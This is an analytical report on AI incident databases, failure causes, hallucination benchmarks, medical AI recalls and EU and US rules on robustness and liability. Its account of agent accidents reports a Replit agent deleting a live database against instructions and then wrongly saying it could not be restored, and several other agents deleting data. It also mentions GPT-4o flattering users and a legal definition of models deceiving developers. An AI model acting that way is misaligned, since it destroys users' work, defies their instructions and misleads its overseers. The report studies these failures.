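Companies hold far more incident records than the public sees. *AI Giants Probe 'Tens of Thousands' of Security Incidents* (Common Dreams, 2026) covers investigations that Axios revealed in September. Most of those incidents are not known to have caused real-world harm (Marcus, *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, 2026), so they can't simply be added to the public count.

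### Why a rising count is not a rising failure rate

The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The OECD's monthly count reached 435 at the start of 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) lists 148 new entries from May to July 2026, up from 109 in the previous three-month roundup.

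Mengesha and colleagues point out that such counts mix three things, which can be written as

recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harms recorded

The 2025 count was 1.55 times the 2024 count. If use doubled and the share of harms recorded stayed the same, harm per use fell by about 22%. If use grew by only 20% and a harm became 30% more likely to reach the database, harm per use stayed about the same. The count alone doesn't show whether one of these happened or systems became more dangerous.

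One person's decision can change the share of incidents that are recorded. At least 15 of the 148 entries from May to July concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton noticed reports of manipulated videos around an election there and worked backward through the local news. He warns that such clusters do not measure how often harm occurs. Some of the new entries describe old events, including a wrongful arrest from 2021. The OECD says that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news.

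To show how the three parts can change independently, Mengesha and colleagues studied conversations in which Americans sought support from a chatbot for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They counted a harm whenever the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 as a multiple of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6 |
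| Matching entries in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 | 9.6 |
| Estimated conversations of this kind | 4 million | 12 million | 3 |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% | 0.56 |

Judging by the databases, the problem grew six- to tenfold. But the researchers estimate that the number of harmful conversations rose by two thirds, while the risk in each conversation fell by almost half. After removing duplicates and general articles about the trend, they found only three separate cases among the 77 entries in the OECD monitor.

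These estimates are rough because Mengesha and colleagues applied OpenAI's data to every chatbot. OpenAI had published the share of its users who show signs of suicidal planning each week (0.15%) and graphs of how well successive models responded in difficult conversations of this kind, but its competitors had not released comparable figures. When Mengesha and colleagues allowed for the uncertainty, they estimated a 59% chance that use rose while harm per use fell, and a 10% chance that both rose. In the remaining 32% of simulations, the trends were too weak to classify.

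If the estimate is right, it counts against the claim that developers neglect rare failures. Such conversations are a tiny part of what chatbots do, and improving them would barely change an average score. But OpenAI made this improvement amid lawsuits and news coverage about users' suicides, so it was responding to more than benchmarks. There were still about 1.6 million more harmful conversations in 2025 than in 2024.

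At least six of the entries added from May to July concern Waymo's driverless taxis, including one about a car that reportedly drove into floodwater in San Antonio. Waymo reports far fewer serious crashes per mile than human drivers have, but somebody who read only the database might conclude that the cars were dangerous. Crash rates can be calculated for driverless taxis because their operators publish how far they drive, but nobody publishes an equivalent figure for most other AI systems.

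### What caused the incidents

Counting the causes of incidents can be useful even when nobody knows the failure rate, because the counts suggest what a more robust system would have prevented. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which AI harmed or could have harmed children, most of them from the OECD monitor. They classified each incident by the failure most directly involved in the harm.

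| Main failure | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment context and governance | 779 | 58.5% |
| Misuse | 297 | 22.3% |
| Model behavior | 196 | 14.7% |
| Privacy and data handling | 59 | 4.4% |

Robustness and reliability failures account for 128 of the 196 incidents classified under model behavior, or 9.6% of the whole collection. Another 47 involve invented information.

The largest category, with 398 incidents, is AI use that violates what people expect in that setting. In 2023, for example, Snap put a chatbot into an app popular with teenagers, and it discussed age-inappropriate topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Another 227 incidents involve broken rules, as when Amazon kept children's voice recordings after their parents had asked it to delete them. Misuse includes students making fake nude images of their classmates. In such cases the software does what its user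 wants, and the victim may never have used it.

The AI Incident Database has a similar mix. Of the 148 entries from May to July, 64 concern scams, political manipulation or fake sexual images. A system that answered more consistently would not have prevented most of these, though one that reliably refused to help with them might have prevented some.

These figures limit how much of the reported harm deployment pressure can explain. Even if developers had perfect incentives to make their models robust, preventing most of the reported harm to children would probably have required something else, such as age checks or control over who can make images of real people.

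The figures are provisional, however. Two people coded each incident, and on a sample of 150 their agreement about the failure was 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. By convention, researchers draw firm conclusions only above 0.80 and tentative ones between 0.67 and 0.80. The coders had particular trouble separating violated expectations from broken rules, and improper use from malicious use. Both categories in each pair are in the same row of the table, so the rows may be more reliable than the categories within them, but Jiao and colleagues do not report agreement for the rows.

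Agreeing on how serious a harm was is even harder. In MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently rated ten incidents, and their agreement about severity was only 0.31 on a similar scale. This is a serious gap in the evidence because worst-case reliability depends on severity as well as frequency.

Assigning each incident only one main failure also hides cases where several failures combined. In 2025, an AI weapons detector at a high school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. Jiao and colleagues classify this as a robustness failure, but they call the model's error ordinary and attribute its severity to the school's procedure for responding to an alert. The Snap case could instead be counted as a robustness failure, since a chatbot that adapted properly to a 13-year-old would arguably be more robust.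 Even if half of the 398 incidents classified as violated expectations were robustness failures, robustness would account for only about 25% of the incidents.

Deployment pressure may still have caused many of the other failures. For instance, a company in a hurry might release a companion app before it has a working age check. The study did not record who developed or deployed each system, or why they released it when they did. Its findings therefore weaken the case that fragile models cause most of the harm, but they do not show whether rushed releases do.

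### When a released product fails

Individual cases show in more detail how a product can fail even when its maker considered it ready. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 did well in OpenAI's own tests before it began flattering users. In November 2026, on the first day of a trial with passengers in Toyooka, Japan, a driverless bus swerved to avoid a large oncoming vehicle and hit a stone wall. Nobody was hurt, and the city suspended the service until it could establish the cause.

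Programming agents have caused a series of similar accidents. In July 2025, an agent from Replit, which sells AI tools for building software, deleted the live database of the investor Jason Lemkin's project after he had told it to make no more changes. It then wrongly reported that it could not restore the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologized and called the deletion unacceptable. He said the company would automatically keep development databases separate from live ones and make backups easier to restore.

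That remedy changed what the agent could reach. It did not depend on the model becoming better at following instructions. Other companies' products went on to fail in much the same way. Atherton's roundup for February to April 2026 includes four reported deletions:

- Claude Code deleted the database of the education site DataTalks.Club, along with the saved copies.
- Google's Antigravity deleted a user's entire D: drive while trying to clear a project's temporary files.
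- Claude Cowork deleted a folder with 15 years of family photographs while organizing a desktop.
- An agent in the programming tool Cursor deleted the live database of a company called PocketOS while it was working on a test version.

Nobody outside the companies knows how many tasks such agents complete without an accident, so the list does not show that agents delete data often. But a benchmark would count each deletion as just one failed task.

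The cause of an incident is also hard to determine from public reports. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides possible causes into how the developer trained and built the system, the circumstances of its use, and particular errors of understanding or action. If an agent deletes a live database, it may have misread its instructions, its scaffold may have lacked a confirmation step, or somebody may have given it a password it didn't need. These causes can also combine. To tell them apart, an investigator needs records of the agent's actions, design documents and information about its tools. Public databases rarely have these, because companies consider them sensitive.

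### Recalls of medical devices

With medical devices, researchers at least know how many products the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorized. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall records in November 2024 and found 182 recalls of 60 devices. The most common reason, in 109 recalls, was an error in diagnosis or measurement. Nearly all AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) procedure, which does not require makers to test them on patients first.

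About 43% of the recalls (79 of 182) came within a year of authorization. The share of devices recalled was much lower, at 3.4% within one year, 6.5% within three years and 8.2% within five.

Lee and colleagues note that 43% is about double the share for all 510(k) devices. Part of that difference may arise because many AI devices are new, and a device that has been on sale for ten months can only have had an early recall. Even after accounting for this, the figures for devices show the risk falling with age. About 3.4% of devices had their first recall in year one, compared with about 1.6% a year over the next two years and 0.9% a year over the two after that. So problems do tend to appear early, which could be because makers release devices before they have found the faults, or because even careful testing misses problems that show up only in hospitals.

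Devices were more likely to be recalled if their FDA summaries reported no clinical validation, meaning no test on patients or their past records (odds ratio 2.8, 95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). If a validated device had a 3% chance of a recall, a similar device without validation would have a chance of about 8%. Devices from publicly traded companies were also more likely to be recalled (odds ratio 5.9, 95% confidence interval 2.4 to 14.6).

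The second result is that publicly traded companies made 53.2% of the devices but accounted for 91.8% of the recalls. They had about 33 recalls per 100 devices, compared with about three per 100 for other makers. This looks like direct evidence of commercial pressure, and Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push publicly traded companies to launch faster.

But the study did not adjust for sales. Suppose two devices have the same hidden fault that appears once in 100,000 uses. If hospitals use the first device a million times a year, they will run into the fault about ten times a year. If they use the second 10,000 times a year, they will run into it about once a decade. The first maker will probably issue a recall, while the second may never learn that it should, even though the devices are equally robust.

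The study's figures suggest this matters. Publicly traded companies accounted for 98.7% of the recalled units, which implies that their average recall covered about seven times as many units as other makers'. Larger companies may also have more staff to look for faults and more to lose by hiding them. To separate these explanations, researchers would need the number of recalls per unit in use. They could also compare a company's devices from before and after it went public. Lee and colleagues did not measure how quickly any company launched its product.

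The study's recall data have other limitations. A single fault that affects several devices counts as several recalls. The categories of cause do not separate faults in the AI from faults elsewhere in a device, and some recalls were for physical or biochemical hazards. The study also leaves out any software fixes that makers released as updates without labeling them recalls.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Fraser and Caiani, 2026) gives weaker support for the link between missing evidence and recalls. Of 903 devices authorized by August 2024, 43 (4.8%) were recalled, half of them within 458 days. At any given time, devices without information about clinical studies were an estimated 1.39 times as likely to be recalled as devices with published studies. However, the 95% interval runs from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are compatible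 with anything from a slightly lower risk to a much higher one.

Several differences between the two studies might explain this. They compared different groups, since a company can test a device without publishing the study. Ren and colleagues measured the time until a recall, while Lee and colleagues looked at whether one had happened. Ren and colleagues also used a statistical method that pulls weak effects toward zero. Together, the studies make it plausible that clinical testing prevents some recalls, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

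Ren and colleagues also estimated that devices with reports of incorrect use had 3.3 times the recall risk of devices without them, though the interval, 0.97 to 10.71, just includes 1, or no difference. If the link is real, some of these devices may have worked well in tests by trained staff but poorly for ordinary users.

### Which incidents companies must report

Better records would make such comparisons easier. Three laws require some reporting, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the laws' definitions.

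The European Union's AI Act covers "serious incidents". These are events in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to somebody's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Once the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, companies will have two days to report a disruption of infrastructure, 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report any other listed incident. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report to the EU's AI Office.

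California's SB 53 applies only to developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose ones, and requires them to report four kinds of "critical safety incident". The first two are death or injury after somebody steals or tampers with a model, and death or injury after the developer loses control of one. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth, which requires no harm, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, uses the same definition. An earlier version of the New York act would have covered only disasters with at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage.

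Most of the failures described so far would fall outside all three laws. An agent that deletes a company's database without injuring anyone does not meet the definition in California or New York. The loss might count as serious harm to property in Europe, but an ordinary programming agent would not normally be a high-risk system. A refund to the wrong customer is too minor to count under any of the laws. The two American laws also place no duty on the many companies that build products on somebody else's model.

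Most near misses also go unreported. Aviation and other dangerous industries collect them systematically because they reveal hazards before anybody is hurt. The EU definition requires actual harm, so the alert about the dialysis patient would not have qualified once the clinician stepped in. A law also can't make a company report incidents it hasn't noticed. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

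Even the reports that companies file may not help buyers. Mengesha and colleagues note that EU reports go to different authorities, which have no duty to combine or publish them, and that neither American law requires public disclosure. A hospital or bank that wants to know how often a product has failed elsewhere will still depend largely on the news, other customers and what the seller chooses to reveal.

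## Is the shortfall caused by incentives or by technical difficulty?

Public records of failures rarely show why a developer released a fragile product. Four explanations are plausible, and several may be right, but each leads to a different prediction.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Developers earn more from average scores | Equally skilled developers differ in robustness, and it improves soon after it starts to pay |
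| Robustness is technically hard | Even developers with strong reasons to build robust systems struggle or take years |
| Robustness follows from capability | More capable models fail less in every way, without special effort |
| Buyers sensibly choose cheap systems and human review | Fragile systems are common where people can check the work, and rare where they can't |

### How often leading models guess

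One test is to compare how often leading developers' models guess instead of admitting ignorance. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark that measures this with questions about precise facts in fields such as law, health, business and software. Models can't search the web and are told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is

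wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly correct answers + questions declined)

The formula leaves out questions the model got right. A rate of 59% means that, of every 100 remaining questions, the model gave wrong answers to 59 and either declined the other 41 or got them partly right.

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports October rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. These differences are too large to be due to chance. The benchmark's current version has 3,000 questions, and Carbon missed about 1,260, so the standard error of its rate is only about 0.9 percentage points.

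If nobody knew how to stop models from guessing, the leading developers should all have high rates. Google's earlier models did, but Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* (2026) reports that Google cut the rate from 88% to 50% between two versions of Gemini Pro with comparable accuracy. The newer version cost the same per token and used only about 2% more tokens on Artificial Analysis' full set of tests. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that by September, Argon's rate was 15% on the older questions. Argon's accuracy was five points lower than its predecessor's, though some of that loss may be lucky guesses that Argon no longer makes.

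The results also suggest that robustness does not simply follow from capability. GPT-6.2 Astra and Carbon are both more capable than their predecessors, GPT-6 Astra and Argon, and both guess more. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, has the third-lowest rate, 8%. Jackson and colleagues found that larger models knew more facts but did not consistently guess less. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy on the benchmark, 57%, and a hallucination rate of 86%, according to BB.LV's *GPT-5.5 at the Top of the AI Rankings* (2026).

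Giving a model more computing time to answer doesn't reliably help either. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* (2026) describes BullshitBench, which tests whether models object to nonsense. GPT-5.5 Pro, which reasons for longer, did worse on it than the standard GPT-5.5. Peter Gostev, who published the result, suspects that the later stages of training matter most.

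### What the hallucination rate leaves out

A low rate doesn't always mean few false answers, because the rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right. Suppose two models each give ten wrong answers to 100 questions. If the first gets 50 right, its rate is 20% (10/50). If the second gets 80 right, its rate is 50% (10/20), although it makes no more mistakes and gets 30 more questions right.

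This matters for the current leader, Claude Fable 5.2. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports that it has an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so Fable answers about 12% of all questions wrongly. The figures marked "about" in the table are calculated the same way.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions | Net score |
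|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | about 57% | about 12 | 67 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | about 17 | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | about 5 | 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | about 2 | 46 |

When Fable doesn't have the correct answer, it guesses about as often as GPT-6.2 Astra, but it gives fewer false answers than Opus 5.5 because it can answer more questions correctly. Greater capability can therefore reduce mistakes even if a model is no better at declining to answer when it doesn't have the answer.

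The best model for a buyer depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with the good a right answer does. Fable is the best choice when the harm is less than about three times the good, Carbon when it is between about three and four times, and Argon when it is more than about four times. A high hallucination rate may therefore reflect a developer's reasonable guess about what most customers want.

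The comparison has other weaknesses:

- Settings differ. Carbon's rate is 4% at medium reasoning effort and 11% at high effort, while the figures for the OpenAI and Anthropic models are for maximum effort.
- The benchmark can't separate a model that knowingly guesses from one that is sincerely mistaken.
- The questions changed in October. Argon's rate fell from 15% to 4% with the new set, while GPT-6 Astra's barely moved, from 51% to 50%. Rates from the two sets are therefore not comparable.
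- GPT-5 wrote the original questions, all in English, which could favor related models. A product that can search the web may also behave quite differently.

None of these is likely to account for the whole gap between 4% and 59%. Carbon's change with effort even supports the view that guessing depends partly on design choices. But we can't infer a motive from the gap, because Google may have cared more about false answers than its competitors did, or its researchers may have found a training method that the others lack.

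### Did models change when the reward changed?

The scoring of this benchmark offers a small clue. Artificial Analysis combines several benchmarks into an "Intelligence Index". According to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, version 4.0 added a measure of recalling facts without guessing. That version appeared in January 2026, and Google released the Gemini model with the much lower rate in February.

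The timing fits the incentive explanation, but a month is very little time for a company to retrain a model in response. Google could have started retraining after the benchmark itself appeared in November 2025, or could have done it for unrelated reasons. OpenAI was scored on the same index and released GPT-5.5 in April with a rate of 86%.

The current index also rewards restraint only modestly. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* weights accuracy on these questions at 10% and avoiding hallucination at 5%. Carbon's accuracy is ten points higher than Argon's, which adds 1 point to its index score. Its hallucination rate is seven points higher, which subtracts 0.35. Carbon therefore gains 0.65 points, although it gives more than twice as many wrong answers.

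A cleaner comparison keeps the model the same and varies the company that runs it. Many companies sell access to the same open-weight models. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) compared 103 such services, covering six models, with copies Artificial Analysis ran itself. Twenty-four services were less accurate by a statistically significant margin. If all the services had matched those copies, chance alone would produce about three such results, assuming the usual 95% intervals.

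Technical difficulty can't be the main reason, since other companies ran the same models without a measurable loss of accuracy. Artificial Analysis explains that providers trade accuracy for speed and lower cost, for instance by storing the model's numbers less precisely, and that some have bugs. This fits the market for lemons, in which sellers cut quality that buyers can't easily see. But the index measures average accuracy, so the result doesn't show that sellers maintain average performance while neglecting rare cases. Some buyers may also know about the loss and prefer the lower price.

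Dissatisfied customers can also give developers an incentive to improve their systems. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what users want, and that most of the feedback was negative. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the company had more work to do to make its models "nice to work with" and said it would prioritize this in upcoming releases. Quick improvement in later versions would suggest that OpenAI had been able to do better but had put other goals first.

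### What driverless cars show

Driverless taxis are a useful test because their failures are visible and expensive. The operator may have to pay for a crash, and regulators can take the cars off the road. The company that develops the software often also runs the taxis, so it bears more of the cost of a mistake than a chatbot developer does.

Waymo's safety record is good, though the company itself calculated that its taxis have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. It estimates the human rate from crash and mileage records for the areas where its taxis operate.

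The result depends on how well that estimate matches the streets and traffic Waymo's cars face, but a moderate error would not overturn it. If human drivers on those roads had only half as many serious crashes as Waymo assumes, its cars would still have 90% fewer than the human drivers.

Stanford HAI describes the early safety records of driverless vehicles as promising but reports that AI agents fail about one in three attempts. Those failures aren't comparable with crashes, since most do little damage. The contrast still fits the incentive explanation, because a company that pays for crashes has good reason to prevent them.

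It also fits the idea that buyers accept fragile systems when people can check the work. Many companies rely on customers to catch their AI agents' mistakes. A programmer, for example, can review an agent's code before using it. Developers of driverless taxis can't rely on passengers in this way, because someone in the back seat has no practical way to correct a bad turn.

Strong incentives did not produce safe self-driving cars quickly, however. Google began the project that became Waymo in 2009, and the service took more than a decade to reach a large scale. Waymo also made the problem easier by limiting where its cars drive. A general-purpose agent has no such limit unless the buyer sets one.

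Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had similar reasons to avoid crashes and did much worse. In October 2023, one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in 2024. The case shows how much one failure can harm a company, and that a company can fail to build a robust system even when its survival depends on building one.

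### Why worst-case training can lower average accuracy

The technical explanation is clearest for adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model fail. A change too small for a person to notice can make an image model mistake a cat for a truck.

Ordinary training adjusts a model to reduce its average error on the training examples. In adversarial training, the developer looks for the most harmful small change to each example and reduces the error on that version:

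minimize the average of [ max over |δ| ≤ ε of error(x + δ) ]

Here x is the original input, δ is the change and ε is the largest change allowed to any part of the input.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues showed in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019) why this can make a model worse on ordinary inputs. Their argument works with a simple artificial dataset. Suppose a model must decide whether the right label is +1 or −1, and it has two sources of information:

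- One strong clue equals the right label 95% of the time and the opposite label otherwise.
- Each of 10,000 weak clues equals 0.03 times the right label, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

Each weak clue is almost useless alone, but averaging them reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 0.01. The signal of 0.03 is then three standard deviations from zero, so the average gives the right label about 99.9% of the time. A model that uses only the strong clue is right 95% of the time.

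If an attacker can move every clue by up to 0.06, they can shift the average of the weak clues from 0.03 to −0.03, and a model that relies on that average will be right only about 0.1% of the time. The strong clue barely changes, so a model that relies on it is still right 95% of the time. Using the weak clues gives the best average score, but a developer who expects attacks should ignore them.

Tsipras and colleagues proved a general limit for data of this kind. If the strong clue is right with probability p, and a model's ordinary error rate is d, its accuracy under attack can be at most

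d × p / (1 − p)

With p = 0.95, a model with 99% ordinary accuracy can be right at most 19% of the time under attack. More computing power or a better training method would not raise this limit, because the conflict between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack comes from the data.

The limit may be less strict for real images. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues found that images of different objects in common datasets usually differ by more than the changes attackers are allowed to make. A model that is both accurate and robust should therefore be possible in principle, and they attributed the trade-off largely to training methods.

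Building a robust system is still difficult. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024) used CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. The best models were almost perfectly accurate on ordinary pictures, but the paper's most robust model was only 74% accurate under attack. The paper predicts that larger models and more data would slowly raise this to a ceiling of about 90%. People also seem to reach only about 90%, since some attacks change a picture so much that its original label no longer fits.

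Researchers who study adversarial attacks compete directly on accuracy under attack, so a lack of reward for robustness can't explain the gap. This is strong evidence that some kinds of robustness are technically hard to achieve. But few customers alter their requests to find a model's weakest point, and improving average accuracy often helps with natural changes, such as photographs from a new camera.

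### Which experiments could separate the explanations

Incentives probably explain more of models' tendency to guess than of their vulnerability to deliberate attacks. Google cut guessing sharply without a large loss of accuracy, while years of direct competition have not solved the problem of adversarial examples. The cause is less clear when agents succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. Their consistency has improved little, but nobody outside the companies knows how hard the companies have tried to improve it.

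To test whether incentives or technical difficulty causes the shortfall, researchers could take several copies of the same pretrained model and train them further with equal computing power. They would reward half the copies for average accuracy and half for succeeding on every attempt, then compare them on new tasks. If the second group became much more consistent with little loss of average accuracy, technical difficulty would be a weak explanation for the current shortfall. If it barely improved, better incentives alone would not help much in the short run.

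The earlier experiments that rewarded models for saying "I don't know" show how models respond to training, but companies might still ignore a similar change in what the market rewards.

Some leaderboards could start penalizing wrong answers or repeating runs on different dates to see how companies respond. Researchers could then check whether new models improved first on the tests that had changed. They would need to keep some related tasks secret, since developers might otherwise improve their models only on the announced ones.

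Testing the explanation based on human review requires an experiment with buyers. Researchers could offer all the buyers the same two systems at realistic prices, but tell only half the buyers how often each system makes serious mistakes. If both groups bought the cheaper system equally often, poor information would not be the main problem. The experiment would not show whether that choice was good for the patients or customers affected.

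## Can laws make robustness pay?

A fully informed buyer may still choose a fragile system if its mistakes mostly hurt other people. Laws can change that choice by requiring a minimum level of robustness before sale, by making companies pay for harm afterward, or by making developers publish their results and submit to audits. Each works only if certain people have the right information.

| Legal route | Who must know what |
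|---|---|
| Requirements before sale | Whoever writes the rule must know how much robustness is enough and how to measure it |
| Liability after harm | Victims must know that a product harmed them and be able to prove it, and companies must expect them to claim |
| Disclosure or audit | Auditors must know what to look for, and buyers must understand the results well enough to choose by them |

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, explained when each approach works better. Liability has an advantage when companies understand their products' risks better than a regulator could. Regulation has an advantage when victims seldom sue, or when a company could not pay for the harm it caused. Suppose a company with $2 million in assets runs a 1-in-1,000 risk of causing $100 million in harm. The expected harm is $100,000, but the company can lose only its assets, so its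 own expected loss is $2,000. It has no financial reason to spend more than that on removing the risk.

Developers usually know more about their AI systems than regulators do, but many of the people harmed by those systems never find out that AI was involved.

### What the EU requires before sale

*Article 15* of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout their life. They must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, including those that arise when they interact with people or other systems. Developers may use backups to achieve this. Developers must also protect their systems against attacks, including adversarial examples.

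The main duties fall on the provider, usually the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended act, shows that these duties apply even if the company is based outside the EU. Breaking the rules can cost a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, though smaller companies face lower limits.

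The rules cover two groups of high-risk systems. The first is stand-alone systems for sensitive uses such as hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties for these systems start on December 2, 2027. The second group is AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate, and the duties for it start on August 2, 2028. An airline's customer-service chatbot would not normally belong to either group.

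Article 15 sets no numerical limit on failures. A program that ranks job applicants might do well on ordinary résumés and badly on those with a career break, and the article does not specify how large a difference would be too much. It also does not specify how to measure robustness, but requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions.

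The act could still give buyers better evidence. Article 15 requires developers to state a system's accuracy in its instructions. Under a separate article, the instructions must also include the level of robustness they tested and any foreseeable circumstances that could lower it. A buyer could then learn before purchase that a system does worse on unusual cases. But the developers of most stand-alone high-risk systems assess their own compliance, so the quality of this evidence depends largely on how hard they look for weaknesses.

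### Where the technical standards stand

The EU leaves the details to harmonized standards, which are technical documents it formally recognizes. Authorities presume that a system following one of them meets the corresponding legal requirement. The European Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write these standards. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists separate specifications for accuracy and robustness in that request.

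The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, updated in October 2026. The delay was one reason the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems. By October 2026, only one harmonized standard for the act had appeared. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains that the standard covers quality management, meaning how a company organizes, documents and controls its work. A company could follow it carefully without learning how many failures are acceptable.

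The standard on robustness is still a draft. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a page from Germany's standards body, DIN, lists a draft on "Accuracy and robustness" for January 2027, about 11 months before the first duties begin. The draft's contents are unclear from public listings. DIN's summary describes a document about transparency, and *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), from the Luxembourg government's Portail Qualité, listed the same document in July under the title "Transparency".

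The standards bodies have shortened their procedure to save time. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), they will skip the final vote on a draft if it gets a favorable response in public consultation, and leave any comments for the next version. The law firm CMS reports that several members of the committee warned this could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called in November 2026 for more openness about how the standards are developed.

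These choices affect the incentive to make systems robust. If the standard requires only average accuracy on a typical mix of cases, a developer can meet it with a system like A from the earlier examples. Requiring separate results on unusual cases and repeated runs gives developers a reason to improve both.

### How American regulators clear medical devices

The FDA compares most new AI devices with older devices instead of setting a new standard for each. Under its 510(k) procedure, the maker must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. The two must have the same intended use. If the technology differs, the maker must also show that the new device is as safe and effective as the older one, and that the differences raise no new kinds of safety question.

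This makes the regulator's job easier, since it only needs to know how the new device compares with the old one. But it also ties the standard to past products, which may have been fragile. Small losses can add up. Suppose reviewers accept a device that catches two percentage points fewer cases than its predecessor, and the next maker uses that device for comparison. After five such steps, a product type that once caught 90% of cases would catch 80%, even though every comparison looked acceptable. The FDA can make such a decline less likely by asking for more data, including tests on patients.

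A maker whose device is much better than the older one gets no extra reward from the procedure and has to persuade hospitals to pay for the improvement. The possible link between missing clinical validation and recalls is some reason to want more testing.

Since late 2022, American law has also let makers submit a plan for future changes along with the device. If the FDA approves the plan, the maker can update its software within the plan's limits without a new application, so it can fix a weakness sooner after discovering it. Whether an update creates new weaknesses depends partly on whether the tests in the plan include rare cases.

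### Who pays when software causes harm

If liability makes companies pay for the harm they cause, they can decide how much prevention is worthwhile, and a regulator doesn't have to choose a level of robustness in advance.

The law does not have to compensate every victim to change a buyer's choice. In the earlier example, system B's robustness saves the buyer $3,300 per 1,000 cases and spares patients or customers $13,200, but costs $5,000. If a share q of those people obtain full compensation from the buyer, B saves the buyer

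$3,300 + $13,200 × q

This exceeds $5,000 once q is above about 13%. If only 5% of victims succeed, B saves the buyer $3,960, so the buyer will still choose A.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive should make such claims easier. It treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market from December 9, 2026. Injured people have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that the developer was careless.

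Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider how people will foreseeably use it, how it interacts with other products and how it may change as it learns. A developer therefore can't defend itself merely by showing a high average score. But the directive doesn't say whether people are entitled to expect fewer than one dangerous answer in 10,000 or in 10 million, so courts will have to decide.

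Proving a defect in an AI system could be very difficult, especially if the same request produces a different answer the next time. The directive helps claimants in several ways:

- A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to make the company disclose relevant evidence.
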